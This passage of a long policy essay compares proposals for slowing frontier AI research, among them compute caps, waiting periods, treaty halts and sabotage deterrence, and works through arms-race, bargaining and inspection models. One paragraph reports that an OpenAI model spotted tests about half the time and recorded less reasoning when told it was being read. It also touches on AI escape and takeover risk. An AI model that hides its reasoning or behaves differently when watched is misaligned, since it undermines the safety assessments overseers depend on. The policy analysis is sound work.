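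His wording would also let a company make a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly greater", and use each one immediately. The loop would then continue without the slow step, like a reactor running on prompt neutrons alone. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the rule covers every improvement.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day trial hopelessly short. Even over the six further generations of models he supposes, the waits would total only 12 weeks. The trial is indeed a very weak brake, but it may be more useful as practice, since nobody has yet shown how a large company would keep a model out of its own research while using it for other work.

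AI Futures Project describes a stricter version, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public might then get a model before the developer's own research staff could use it. Unlike a delay in public release, this rule would restrict companies' use of their newest models to develop the next ones. The weak point of any such waiting period is breakout, because a company that leaves the agreement already has the forbidden model on its computers and can start using it the same day.

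Checkpoints have the advantage of slowing development only where somebody has found a danger. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei also thinks assessments of behaviour are harder to get round than limits on compute. But assessments have problems too. Rodriguez says Astra, an OpenAI model, detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it.

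The AI Futures Project at first thought the best system in principle was one similar to checkpoints, in which independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and the government would set a maximum. In its example, three companies are each allowed a risk of about 1 per cent a month, which adds up to roughly 40 per cent over 17 months, compared with 75 per cent for development at full speed. By comparison, the American limit for catastrophic failure in an aircraft is one in a billion per flight hour. By December Lifland preferred capping research compute to blocking models on the basis of safety evidence. This seems the better choice for now, because auditors can count chips, but nobody can yet measure a 1 per cent monthly risk, and companies would press the assessors for a lower number.

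### Building defences first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out a related programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). It favours technologies that protect people without concentrating power, such as better indoor air filtration, early detection of epidemics and software proven free of certain faults.

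These measures raise the margin M, the amount a technology can grow between the first warning and irreversible damage, without changing the feedback. If better defences make M ten times larger, people gain 3.3 doublings in which to respond. That is 13 months if the technology doubles every four months but less than seven if it doubles every two, so the same improvement in defence adds less time as growth accelerates.

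Defences do well on the other tests. No overhang builds up, and a country that filters the air in its hospitals benefits even if no other country does the same. If the filters turn out to be unnecessary, it has wasted some money. But it is hard to know what counts as defensive, since an AI system that finds software faults for a bank can also find them for a thief. It is also unclear what defence would work against a system that had escaped its developers' control and was better than people at finding weaknesses.

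Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough if very powerful AI arrived soon. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies to keep running. This would slow AI development sharply, but if a 99 per cent cut ended suddenly, available compute would rise a hundredfold in a day, before counting any improvement in software.

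### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The options so far need a law or an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of restraint that needs neither, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state knows this, so none makes the attempt. The paper argues that the world is already close to this position, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what they would respond to and by building data centres away from cities.

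This is worth taking seriously because rivals may resort to sabotage whatever anyone recommends. Chan and colleagues also warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could provoke threats or pre-emptive attacks. If sabotage is likely anyway, rules that everyone understands are better than improvisation.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI progress is continuous and much of it is hidden. States may therefore not know when a rival has crossed a line. The difficulty of measuring AI research supports their argument. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. Deterrence survived the Cold War even though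 red lines were often vague, but the uncertainty then was more about how a state would respond than about whether an attack had happened.

Sabotage may also achieve little. At the rates in the overhang example, destroying nine-tenths of a country's AI chips would set its effective compute back by only about 14 months if its software research continued. The victim would have good reason to hide and disperse what it rebuilt, which would make the next attack harder and agreement on inspection less likely. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* predicts that such attacks would start small and continue until the parties could no longer race or no longer attack, which between nuclear powers would probably mean a catastrophic war. States have often endured covert attacks without escalating, so that outcome is not inevitable. But war is the one outcome here that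 nobody could undo, and the threat of attack gives each side a reason to finish before its rival is ready to strike.

### A halt or a slowdown by treaty

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Parties would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and keep it under monitoring. Existing AI applications could continue.

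The treaty would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. It needs this ban because a limit on operations alone would become looser as software became more efficient. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, then within three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 20 times as much compute today.

A pause comes closer to stopping the loop itself than any other proposal, and it does not rely on anyone's ability to certify a model as safe. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* observes that this seems to assume China would not join. If a treaty included China, his remaining reasons to oppose it would be AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

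A halt to training is simple but fragile. If chip factories keep working, the jump in capability that a party could make by resuming training grows each year, and a party that leaves the treaty might need only the few months of a training run to make it. So the treaty has to limit or disable chips as well as training. Each month this adds to the breakout time gives the other parties another month to respond.

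*AI 2040: Plan A*, another AI Futures Project proposal, takes more account of this problem. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes it as a joint pause by the United States and China, lasting a couple of years, while existing AI continues to spread through the economy. The group says the plan would alter data centres so that they could run existing models but not train new ones. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", because the group recognises that unused chips are "dry tinder" for very fast growth if the agreement dissolves. If every party expects to lose its chips in a collapse, none can expect to gain from the stored compute by causing one.

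Plan A would also make all AI research public. This would make cheating easier to notice and reduce the reward for making new discoveries, since competitors could use them too. But countries outside the agreement could also use them, so total openness works best if the members control nearly all the advanced chips, and could be a serious mistake otherwise.

The extra time may justify these complications. AI Futures Project thinks one country acting alone can gain a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. The difference matters if Lifland is right that safe superhuman AI is more than a year or two of research away. Amodei seems more optimistic, and neither has evidence that would settle the question.

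### A central authority with wide surveillance

A treaty between states assumes that states can control what happens on their territory. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies for which such a treaty would not be enough. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. Even if almost everybody refrained, a very few people among billions could cause a catastrophe. Preventing this would require surveillance good enough to stop nearly every attempt, and dangers that come from states would require effective global government. His most extreme illustration is a device that everyone wears, with cameras and microphones that computers monitor continuously. He presents this as what safety might require in such a world and does not recommend it for ours.

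AI does not require anything like this yet, because frontier training takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But if software efficiency triples each year, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about ten in eight or nine years. Enforcing a limit on training would then require monitoring small offices and private houses. This is a strong argument for restraining software research while training still needs large data centres.

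The authority fails the test of reversal, because an organisation able to stop any dangerous project could also stop any attempt to abolish it. States that expected a rival to capture it would have a reason to race for the technology before the authority took power, so even proposing it could be destabilising.

### When delay is worth its cost

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) models a new technology that raises productivity but may cause a disaster. The more productive the technology is, the more damage the disaster does, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society is unsure at first whether the danger exists, and becomes more confident that it doesn't as time passes without a disaster.

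Suppose people think there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that a real danger would become apparent at a rate of 0.5 a year. If no sign of it appears, the probability falls to 27 per cent after two years and 12 per cent after four. It is therefore best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because faster improvement makes a future disaster larger relative to the benefit of using the technology today. This raises the value of waiting to find out whether the danger is real.

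The result depends on people learning as time passes, even if they use the technology little. If they can learn only by using it, they learn less by waiting, and careful early trials become more valuable. The model is about adoption, whereas the loop in AI research runs inside the companies that develop the technology. The model can still be applied there by treating AI research as another industry that adopts the technology. In the model, late adoption is better where damage would be large and hard to reverse, which describes AI research better than, say, translation. A rule requiring AI companies to wait before using their own newest models would delay adoption there.

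Delaying AI also harms the people it would have helped. Amodei, whose father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. IFP, an American think tank, says a slowdown could mean losing benefits such as faster growth and new treatments. It would shift resources away from automated AI research only after that research crossed set thresholds of severe risk. A halt on stronger models would still preserve some of the benefit because, as Rodriguez says, today's models would stay in use.

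If more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, delaying it by two years would mean about 12 million more deaths. On a rough calculation that counts only people now alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.15 percentage points. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would bring around a 50 per cent chance of an AI takeover. For anyone near his view, the delay is easily worthwhile. People who think the risk is tiny, or that a delay would only produce an overhang and a worse race, will reach the opposite conclusion from the same calculation.

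They also disagree about when to start. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Christiano wants to slow down now, until developers and governments have the security and governance they need to slow down more sharply later. AI Futures Project is confident about strong limits only once AI fully automates software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030, but it would try moderate limits immediately. There is a good case for an early trial even if limits would be most valuable later, because a government that has never checked how a company uses its chips is unlikely to learn how in the few critical months.

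No option does well on every test, but several make up for each other's weaknesses. One country could begin with defences, a waiting period that covers small improvements as well as large ones, and a cap on research compute. A longer halt needs the participation of other countries, limits on chips, and a schedule for lifting it, all agreed before it starts.

| Option | Feedback | Overhang | Breakout | If some stay out | Reversal |
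|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | Slows it, but growth can still accelerate | Moderate, larger if chip stocks grow | Days to months | They gain, though less if they were copying | Easy, but risky if sudden |
| Wait before using new models for research | Slows every round | Small | Immediate | They gain a little each round | Easy |
| Capability checkpoints | Slows it only if the tests work | Depends on how long developers must stop | Short, since the model may already exist | They gain whenever a member has to stop | Easy |
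| Defences first | Little effect | None | Does not apply | Members still benefit | Easy |
| Threatened sabotage | Uncertain, and may encourage secret racing | Moderate, since knowledge survives | Depends on what rivals can see | Needs no members, only capable rivals | War cannot be undone |
| Treaty halt | Nearly stops it if research stops too | Very large unless chips are limited | Months, or longer if chips are disabled | Capable outsiders could defeat it | Possible, but needs a gradual release |
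| Negotiated slowdown (Plan A) | Stops it for a time, then slows it | Large, with destruction of chips as the safeguard | Longer if data centres cannot train | Outsiders gain from published research | Possible, but needs a gradual release |
| Central authority | Could stop it | Large if it collapses | Long while surveillance works | Fails unless nearly everyone is included | Very hard |

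## Finding terms that every party prefers to no agreement

Most of these options require rivals to hold back together. This is difficult because rivalry is itself a feedback loop, which would exist even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described such a loop with two equations. In the form given by *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, they are

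dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and k and l are how strongly each country arms in response to the other. The damping, α and β, comes from the expense and fatigue of keeping up defences. Grievances add a constant push, g and h, whatever the other side does. The race is stable if αβ is greater than kl.

If the countries are alike, each country's arms settle at g/(α − k). The table shows each country's arms when both start with none, the damping α is 1 and the push g is 10.

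| Reaction strength | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 19.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 63 | 99 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 172 | about 14,700 | Never settles |

After one year, the race that never settles looks almost the same as the other two. Even that race is not runaway growth in the strict sense, because its growth rate falls towards a steady 10 per cent a year. But rivalry can combine with the feedback inside AI research. If better AI made research cheaper and so cut the damping from 1 to 0.8, a race with a reaction strength of 0.9 would never settle, instead of settling at 100.

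Because stability depends on the product of the two reactions, one calm party can steady a race. If one country reacts with a strength of 2 and the other with 0.3, the product is 0.6, which is low enough for the race to settle. But the calm country ends up with fewer arms, 32.5 units against its rival's 75.

Adding a third country can make a stable race unstable. With reaction strengths of 0.6, any two countries settle at 25 each. Three countries never settle, because each reacts to two rivals and the combined reaction of 1.2 exceeds the damping. An agreement between two leading developers may therefore fail to stabilize a race that includes a third.

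Good intentions may not be enough to prevent an arms race either. If both countries are contented, with a push of −10 each, but react to each other's arms with a strength of 1.1, they disarm when both start below 100 units and race when both start above 100. Richardson thought that much of what people condemn as aggression is defensiveness.

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Spending above a baseline of £195 million rose from about £4 million to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million, at least doubling every year. The fit is striking, but it is based on five years of data, and Richardson took the baseline from the same figures.

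Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that two countries' military spending could grow in the same way if each country's arms industry drove it and neither country reacted to the other. Later studies found little evidence for stable equations of the kind Richardson proposed. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to follow such equations from 1962 but stopped doing so after 1997, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson said the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

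The model therefore forecasts poorly, but it helps sort remedies. A tax on research compute raises the damping, and good evidence that a rival is not racing weakens the reaction. Either can make an unstable race stable. Settling a grievance reduces only the constant push, so it lowers the level at which a stable race settles but can't stabilize an unstable one.

### Why rivals cut corners on safety

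Richardson's countries decide only how much to arm. AI developers also decide how careful to be, and care takes time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice as a game with four steps:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
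3. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits everyone.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

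The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

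or at complete safety if this figure exceeds 1. The next table applies the model's formulas with μ set at 2, so that the range of capabilities is twice the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
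| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Chance of disaster in each case.*

Adding teams raises the danger here because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own carelessness, while the advantage it gains by cutting corners stays the same. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the danger, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For example, if μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

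When the race is close, it is dangerous for teams to know how close their rivals are. At an enmity of 1, a team in second place would drop every precaution to win, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The leader might have been more careful if it hadn't known how close its rival was.

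These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner, a single moment of danger and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, with no inspection or regulation. Its more useful result is that lower enmity always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

### When it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

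The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and let luck play a part in a race between two states. They call the importance of a small lead its "decisiveness", m. If one state's net performance is ahead by 0.1, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.1m))

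where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.7. That chance is 52 per cent when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10 and over 99 per cent when m is 50.

When both sides' capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one gains little by taking risks, but states that find they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. In one set of simulations with high enmity, this second effect makes public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge once m exceeds about 6, while public knowledge is safer below that.

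Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up the race. American officials believed they were behind and hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. In the space race, by contrast, the two sides were close and the Soviet lead was public. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Both cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations.

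The model is relevant to the reporting rules that Chan and colleagues recommend for AI companies. If the leading companies are close together and a small lead matters greatly, publishing each one's exact position could make them less careful. Reporting only to a regulator would speed up control without telling rivals how close they are.

The model also implies that both states take less care when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, since each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. This is worrying for AI, because a developer does not have to be winning to cause an accident.

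### What happened when people played out the race

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, allows for persuasion, anger and bad faith, which a formal model leaves out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Usually, two teams played governments and two played technology companies. Each turn, a team divided its research effort among projects and chose up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty or stealing a rival's secrets. It could hide its choices from the other teams.

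When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own work. Blocs usually formed along national lines, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Negotiations held under time pressure near the end usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. Even when teams reached a hasty agreement, somebody often broke it in the closing minutes.

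The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and then signed treaties with strict verification. The facilitators also came to think that an agreement had to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states.

These games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The three facilitators designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also built the game so that companies would outpace any government that did not act early, so that frequent outcome is unsurprising. The failure of late bargaining is more informative, because the rules did not require bargaining to fail.

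### A worked bargain

An example with invented numbers shows when acceptable terms exist. Two developers, a leader and a follower, are racing. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If there is no catastrophe, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Restraint would avoid the catastrophe and give the two developers 98 to divide. This is less than their combined total of 120 from a race without a catastrophe, because restraint delays the benefits.

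If the chance of catastrophe is p, racing is worth this much to each:

Leader: (1 − p) × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 84 × (1 − p)

Follower: (1 − p) × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20) = 36 × (1 − p)

Each party will accept restraint only if it gets at least that much. Together they need 120 × (1 − p), so 98 is enough only if p is above about 18 per cent.

| Estimated risk of catastrophe | Leader needs | Follower needs | Total | Left over from 98 |
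|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 10% | 75.6 | 32.4 | 108 | −10 |
| Both say 30% | 58.8 | 25.2 | 84 | 14 |
| Leader 5%, follower 30% | 79.8 | 25.2 | 105 | −7 |
| Leader 30%, follower 5% | 58.8 | 34.2 | 93 | 5 |

In this example, any division of the 98 would leave at least one developer preferring to race, despite a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The calculation counts catastrophe only as the loss of the developers' own prize and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

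### Why the parties may fail to agree

The last two rows of the table swap the same two risk estimates between the companies, and a deal is possible only when the leader has the higher one. A deal requires the weighted average of the estimates to reach 18 per cent, and the leader's estimate has 70 per cent of the weight because the leader expects more from the race. If the leader puts the risk at 5 per cent, the follower would have to put it at nearly 50 per cent before both would accept any division. If the follower puts it at 30 per cent, the leader would only have to move from 5 per cent to a little over 13. Evidence that raises the leader's estimate therefore does more to make a deal possible than evidence that raises the follower's by the same amount.

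Unequal positions can also prevent agreement. If both parties put the risk at 30 per cent, some terms would suit both, but the leader would reject an equal split of 49 each because it needs 58.8. It would accept an equal split only if it put the risk at about 42 per cent or more. If both put the risk between 18 and 42 per cent, a follower that insists on equal shares will prevent an agreement that would have left it better off. A uniform cap can fail for this reason.

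Sometimes the parties can't divide the gains as they like. For example, restraint might preserve the leader's advantage, and so be worth 80 to the leader but only 18 to the follower. At a shared estimate of 30 per cent, the follower would refuse because it needs 25.2, even though the total is still 98. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, notes that such cases are less common than they seem, because rivals usually have other issues on which to compromise and could even draw lots for a prize they can't split. A draw that gave the leader a 65 per cent chance of the whole 98 would be worth 63.7 to the leader and 34.3 to the follower, which is enough for both, but the loser would have to accept the result.

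These obstacles resemble those that can keep states from settling a dispute without war. Fighting destroys lives and property, so two states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, but that two problems can still stop rational leaders from reaching them. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reason to misrepresent it. The second is that they may be unable to make promises the other side believes.

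Private information can block the bargain even when both developers put the risk at 30 per cent. If the follower wrongly thinks the race is even, it expects 42 from racing. The leader still needs 58.8, so they need 100.8 between them. The leader could truthfully disclose its lead, but the follower can't trust the claim, because the leader would have the same reason to claim a large lead if it had none. Each side can also demand a larger share by claiming to see little risk.

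Proof of the leader's position would remove this obstacle. But if it showed that the two companies were close and the talks then failed, they might race more recklessly. A neutral body that examined both companies and reported only whether acceptable terms existed would reduce that danger.

The hardest problem is whether the parties will keep their promises. Suppose the two agree on terms worth 65 to the leader and 33 to the follower, and either could guarantee a win by secretly breaking the agreement. At a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, a cheat would expect 70, more than either party gets by complying, and the victim would expect only 14. The follower would have to be about 59 per cent confident that the leader would comply before it preferred the agreement to an open race. The leader has more to lose, so it would need about 88 per cent confidence in the follower. If the parties don't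 have that much confidence in each other, inspection has to make up the difference.

Promises are even harder to trust when the balance of power is shifting, because a country that expects its rival to become far stronger may doubt any assurance about how the rival will behave afterwards. The LessWrong post argues that this doubt could lead to pre-emptive war before advanced AI arrives, a more violent form of the sabotage threats discussed earlier.

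### How attitudes to risk change the terms

Two parties may agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) explores this with a simple example in which society must choose how many years to use AI before stopping. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of ending human existence.

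The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who are already well off, which Jones describes with a coefficient of risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each doubling is worth the same) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

He starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, and they should stop accepting the risk when it reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 here. With a risk aversion of 1, the ratio rises slowly, so they should accept the risk for decades. With a risk aversion of 2, it reaches 10 after a modest rise in consumption. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the limit falls to 5, which Americans already exceed,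 so they should stop immediately at all three levels of risk aversion.

The table shows that reasonable people can share every factual belief and still choose risks that differ by a factor of eight or more. It can't be used to decide how much danger to accept, because Jones made up the two annual risks to illustrate the trade-off. People in poor countries may accept more danger than people in rich ones because they have more to gain from growth. Jones also finds that much larger risks can become acceptable if AI lengthens lives. The gain and the possible loss are then both years of life, and extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

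His model has one decision-maker and no rivals, but the same reasoning changes the worked bargain. The earlier figures treat 100 as five times as good as 20. If each developer's satisfaction instead rises with the square root of what it gets, 100 is only about 2.2 times as good as 20, and a certain share becomes more attractive relative to a gamble. In the case that failed, where the leader put the risk at 5 per cent and the follower put it at 30, the leader would now accept as little as a certain 71.4 and the follower a certain 15.2. Together they need 86.6. The deal was 7 short before and now has more than 11 to spare, although neither developer has changed its estimate of the risk.

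This advantage depends on restraint being the safe choice. A cautious developer will be less willing to sign if it thinks the agreement is likely to collapse and leave it behind.

### Making acceptable terms easier to find

Side payments are the most direct remedy when restraint is worth enough in total but one party gets too little. In the example where restraint gives the leader 80 and the follower 18, the leader could transfer any amount between 7.2 and 21.2 and leave both better off than in a race. The transfer could be money, access to chips, a trade concession or a share in the leader's products.

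Some concessions would make the race more dangerous if the agreement later failed. A leader that shares its best research methods helps the follower catch up, and close races are often more dangerous. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a deal in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes last without outside enforcement because both sides do better by continuing it. But when technological leadership is very valuable, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

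Outsiders can also pay to make an agreement possible. When the developers are 7 short, governments that fear the catastrophe could add the missing 7. These governments can't defeat the measure, so they aren't parties to it, but they may have more at stake than the companies do. However, a developer might exaggerate its willingness to race so that it gets paid more.

The parties can also bind themselves in advance to share the benefits of winning. If the winner must give the loser 30 of its 100, winning is worth 70 and losing 50. At a 30 per cent risk, the leader then expects 46.2 from a race and the follower 37.8, so an equal split of 49 becomes acceptable to both. Neither party gains by cheating, because even a cheat who was certain to win would expect 49, the same as it gets by complying. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.3.

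Sharing the prize reduces the shortfall but does not settle a disagreement about risk. If the leader puts the risk at 5 per cent and the follower puts it at 30, the shortfall drops from 7 to 2.5. The companies would also need an arrangement that prevents the winner from backing out of paying, such as exchanging shares beforehand.

Guaranteeing a loser's security, as the Intelligence Rising facilitators recommend for states, can also make states less willing to accept restraint. If the guarantee raises the value of losing from 20 to 50 and costs the winner nothing, both sides have less reason to cut corners. But racing is now worth more to them in total, so if restraint still yields 98, they will accept it only when the risk is above about 35 per cent. It would be better to make the guarantee part of the agreement on restraint, so that a state that refuses restraint doesn't receive it.

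A conditional commitment deals with the fear of slowing down alone. Each party promises to act only if the others named in the promise do the same. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the leading American companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. In the interview Gardels describes, Stuart Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would both stop if everyone else agreed to.

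A party risks little by promising to stop if its rivals do, since it can carry on as before if they refuse. It can also easily make this promise without meaning it. To be useful, the promise has to specify what each party will stop doing, who else must sign and what evidence will show that they have stopped. The parties' lists of required signatories must also match. If one company's promise depends on a Chinese developer joining, and that developer's promise depends on a third company that never signs, none of them has to stop.

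Unequal positions are easier to handle if the parties agree before anyone knows who will lead. If each developer has an even chance of winning and both put the risk at 30 per cent, each expects 42 from a race and so prefers the 49 from an equal split. Both then prefer an equal split at any risk above about 18 per cent, instead of the 42 per cent needed once one of them is clearly ahead. Hurried talks near the end went badly in the games, which also suggests starting early. However, people know less about the danger at that stage and may think it too small to justify an agreement.

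An early agreement also has to hold after one developer takes the lead. A developer with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 58.8 from a race but only 49 from staying in the agreement, so it will want to leave or renegotiate. If the two developers had already exchanged shares in the prize, and leaving did not cancel those shares, the leader would expect only 46.2 from a race and would do better to stay.

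## Checking compliance and answering violations

The bargain in the worked example depended on inspection wherever the parties did not trust each other, but states often refuse inspection, even of weapons that are easy to count.

### Why states refuse inspection

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), rivals could often have reached the same settlement for less by agreeing to limits, but they seldom do. A state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, so fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors also learn other things, as when a team searching a military base for banned missiles learns how to attack the base.

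Inspection must therefore make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worth trying. But above a certain chance of detection, inspection is no longer safe for the inspected side, because the inspectors' government would do better to break the agreement and use what it had learned. A deal survives only if the minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating is no higher than that limit.

If we leave out a small discount for delay, the condition for the floor in Coe and Vaynman's model is

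[q + d(1 − q)] × S ≥ qG − c

Here q is the chance that a secret project succeeds within one period, d is the chance of detecting a project that has not yet succeeded, and c is what the project costs. G is how much better off a cheating party would be after succeeding than after being punished. S is the value the agreement saves, so it is also the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheating party loses that reward if the project succeeds, because the party's new power becomes obvious, or if the project fails and the other side detects it.

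Suppose a country has promised not to train AI models above a certain size. A secret attempt costs 2 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 150, and the agreement saves 20. The right-hand side is then 13, and the chance of detection must be at least 61 per cent.

If the country's AI chips are in a few commercial data centres that do no military work, inspectors might reach an 80 per cent chance of detection before they learned anything dangerous. The agreement can then hold at any chance of detection between 61 and 80 per cent. If the same chips are on military bases, next to equipment for breaking codes and planning strikes, inspectors might reach only 40 per cent before learning something dangerous. No level of inspection is then acceptable to both sides, although both would gain from the agreement.

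Coe and Vaynman find that without a ceiling on inspection, some agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Inspection could then be perfect, so a side that cheated would do no better than if there had never been an agreement.

The floor and ceiling depend on what the agreement limits. Inspectors have to look harder for things that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products. They also have to look harder when a small violation would greatly change the balance of power, so a total ban needs closer inspection than a limit of a hundred weapons.

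Between the world wars, France wanted inspectors to confirm that Germany remained militarily weaker, but Britain resisted inspections that might expose its own weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing weaknesses in Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors after 1991 and in Cold War negotiations. The arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the share that the trade-off caused could be much smaller.

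### What inspectors could check in AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how to check rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The party produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require.
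- Declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres.
- There are no large hidden data centres or collections of chips.

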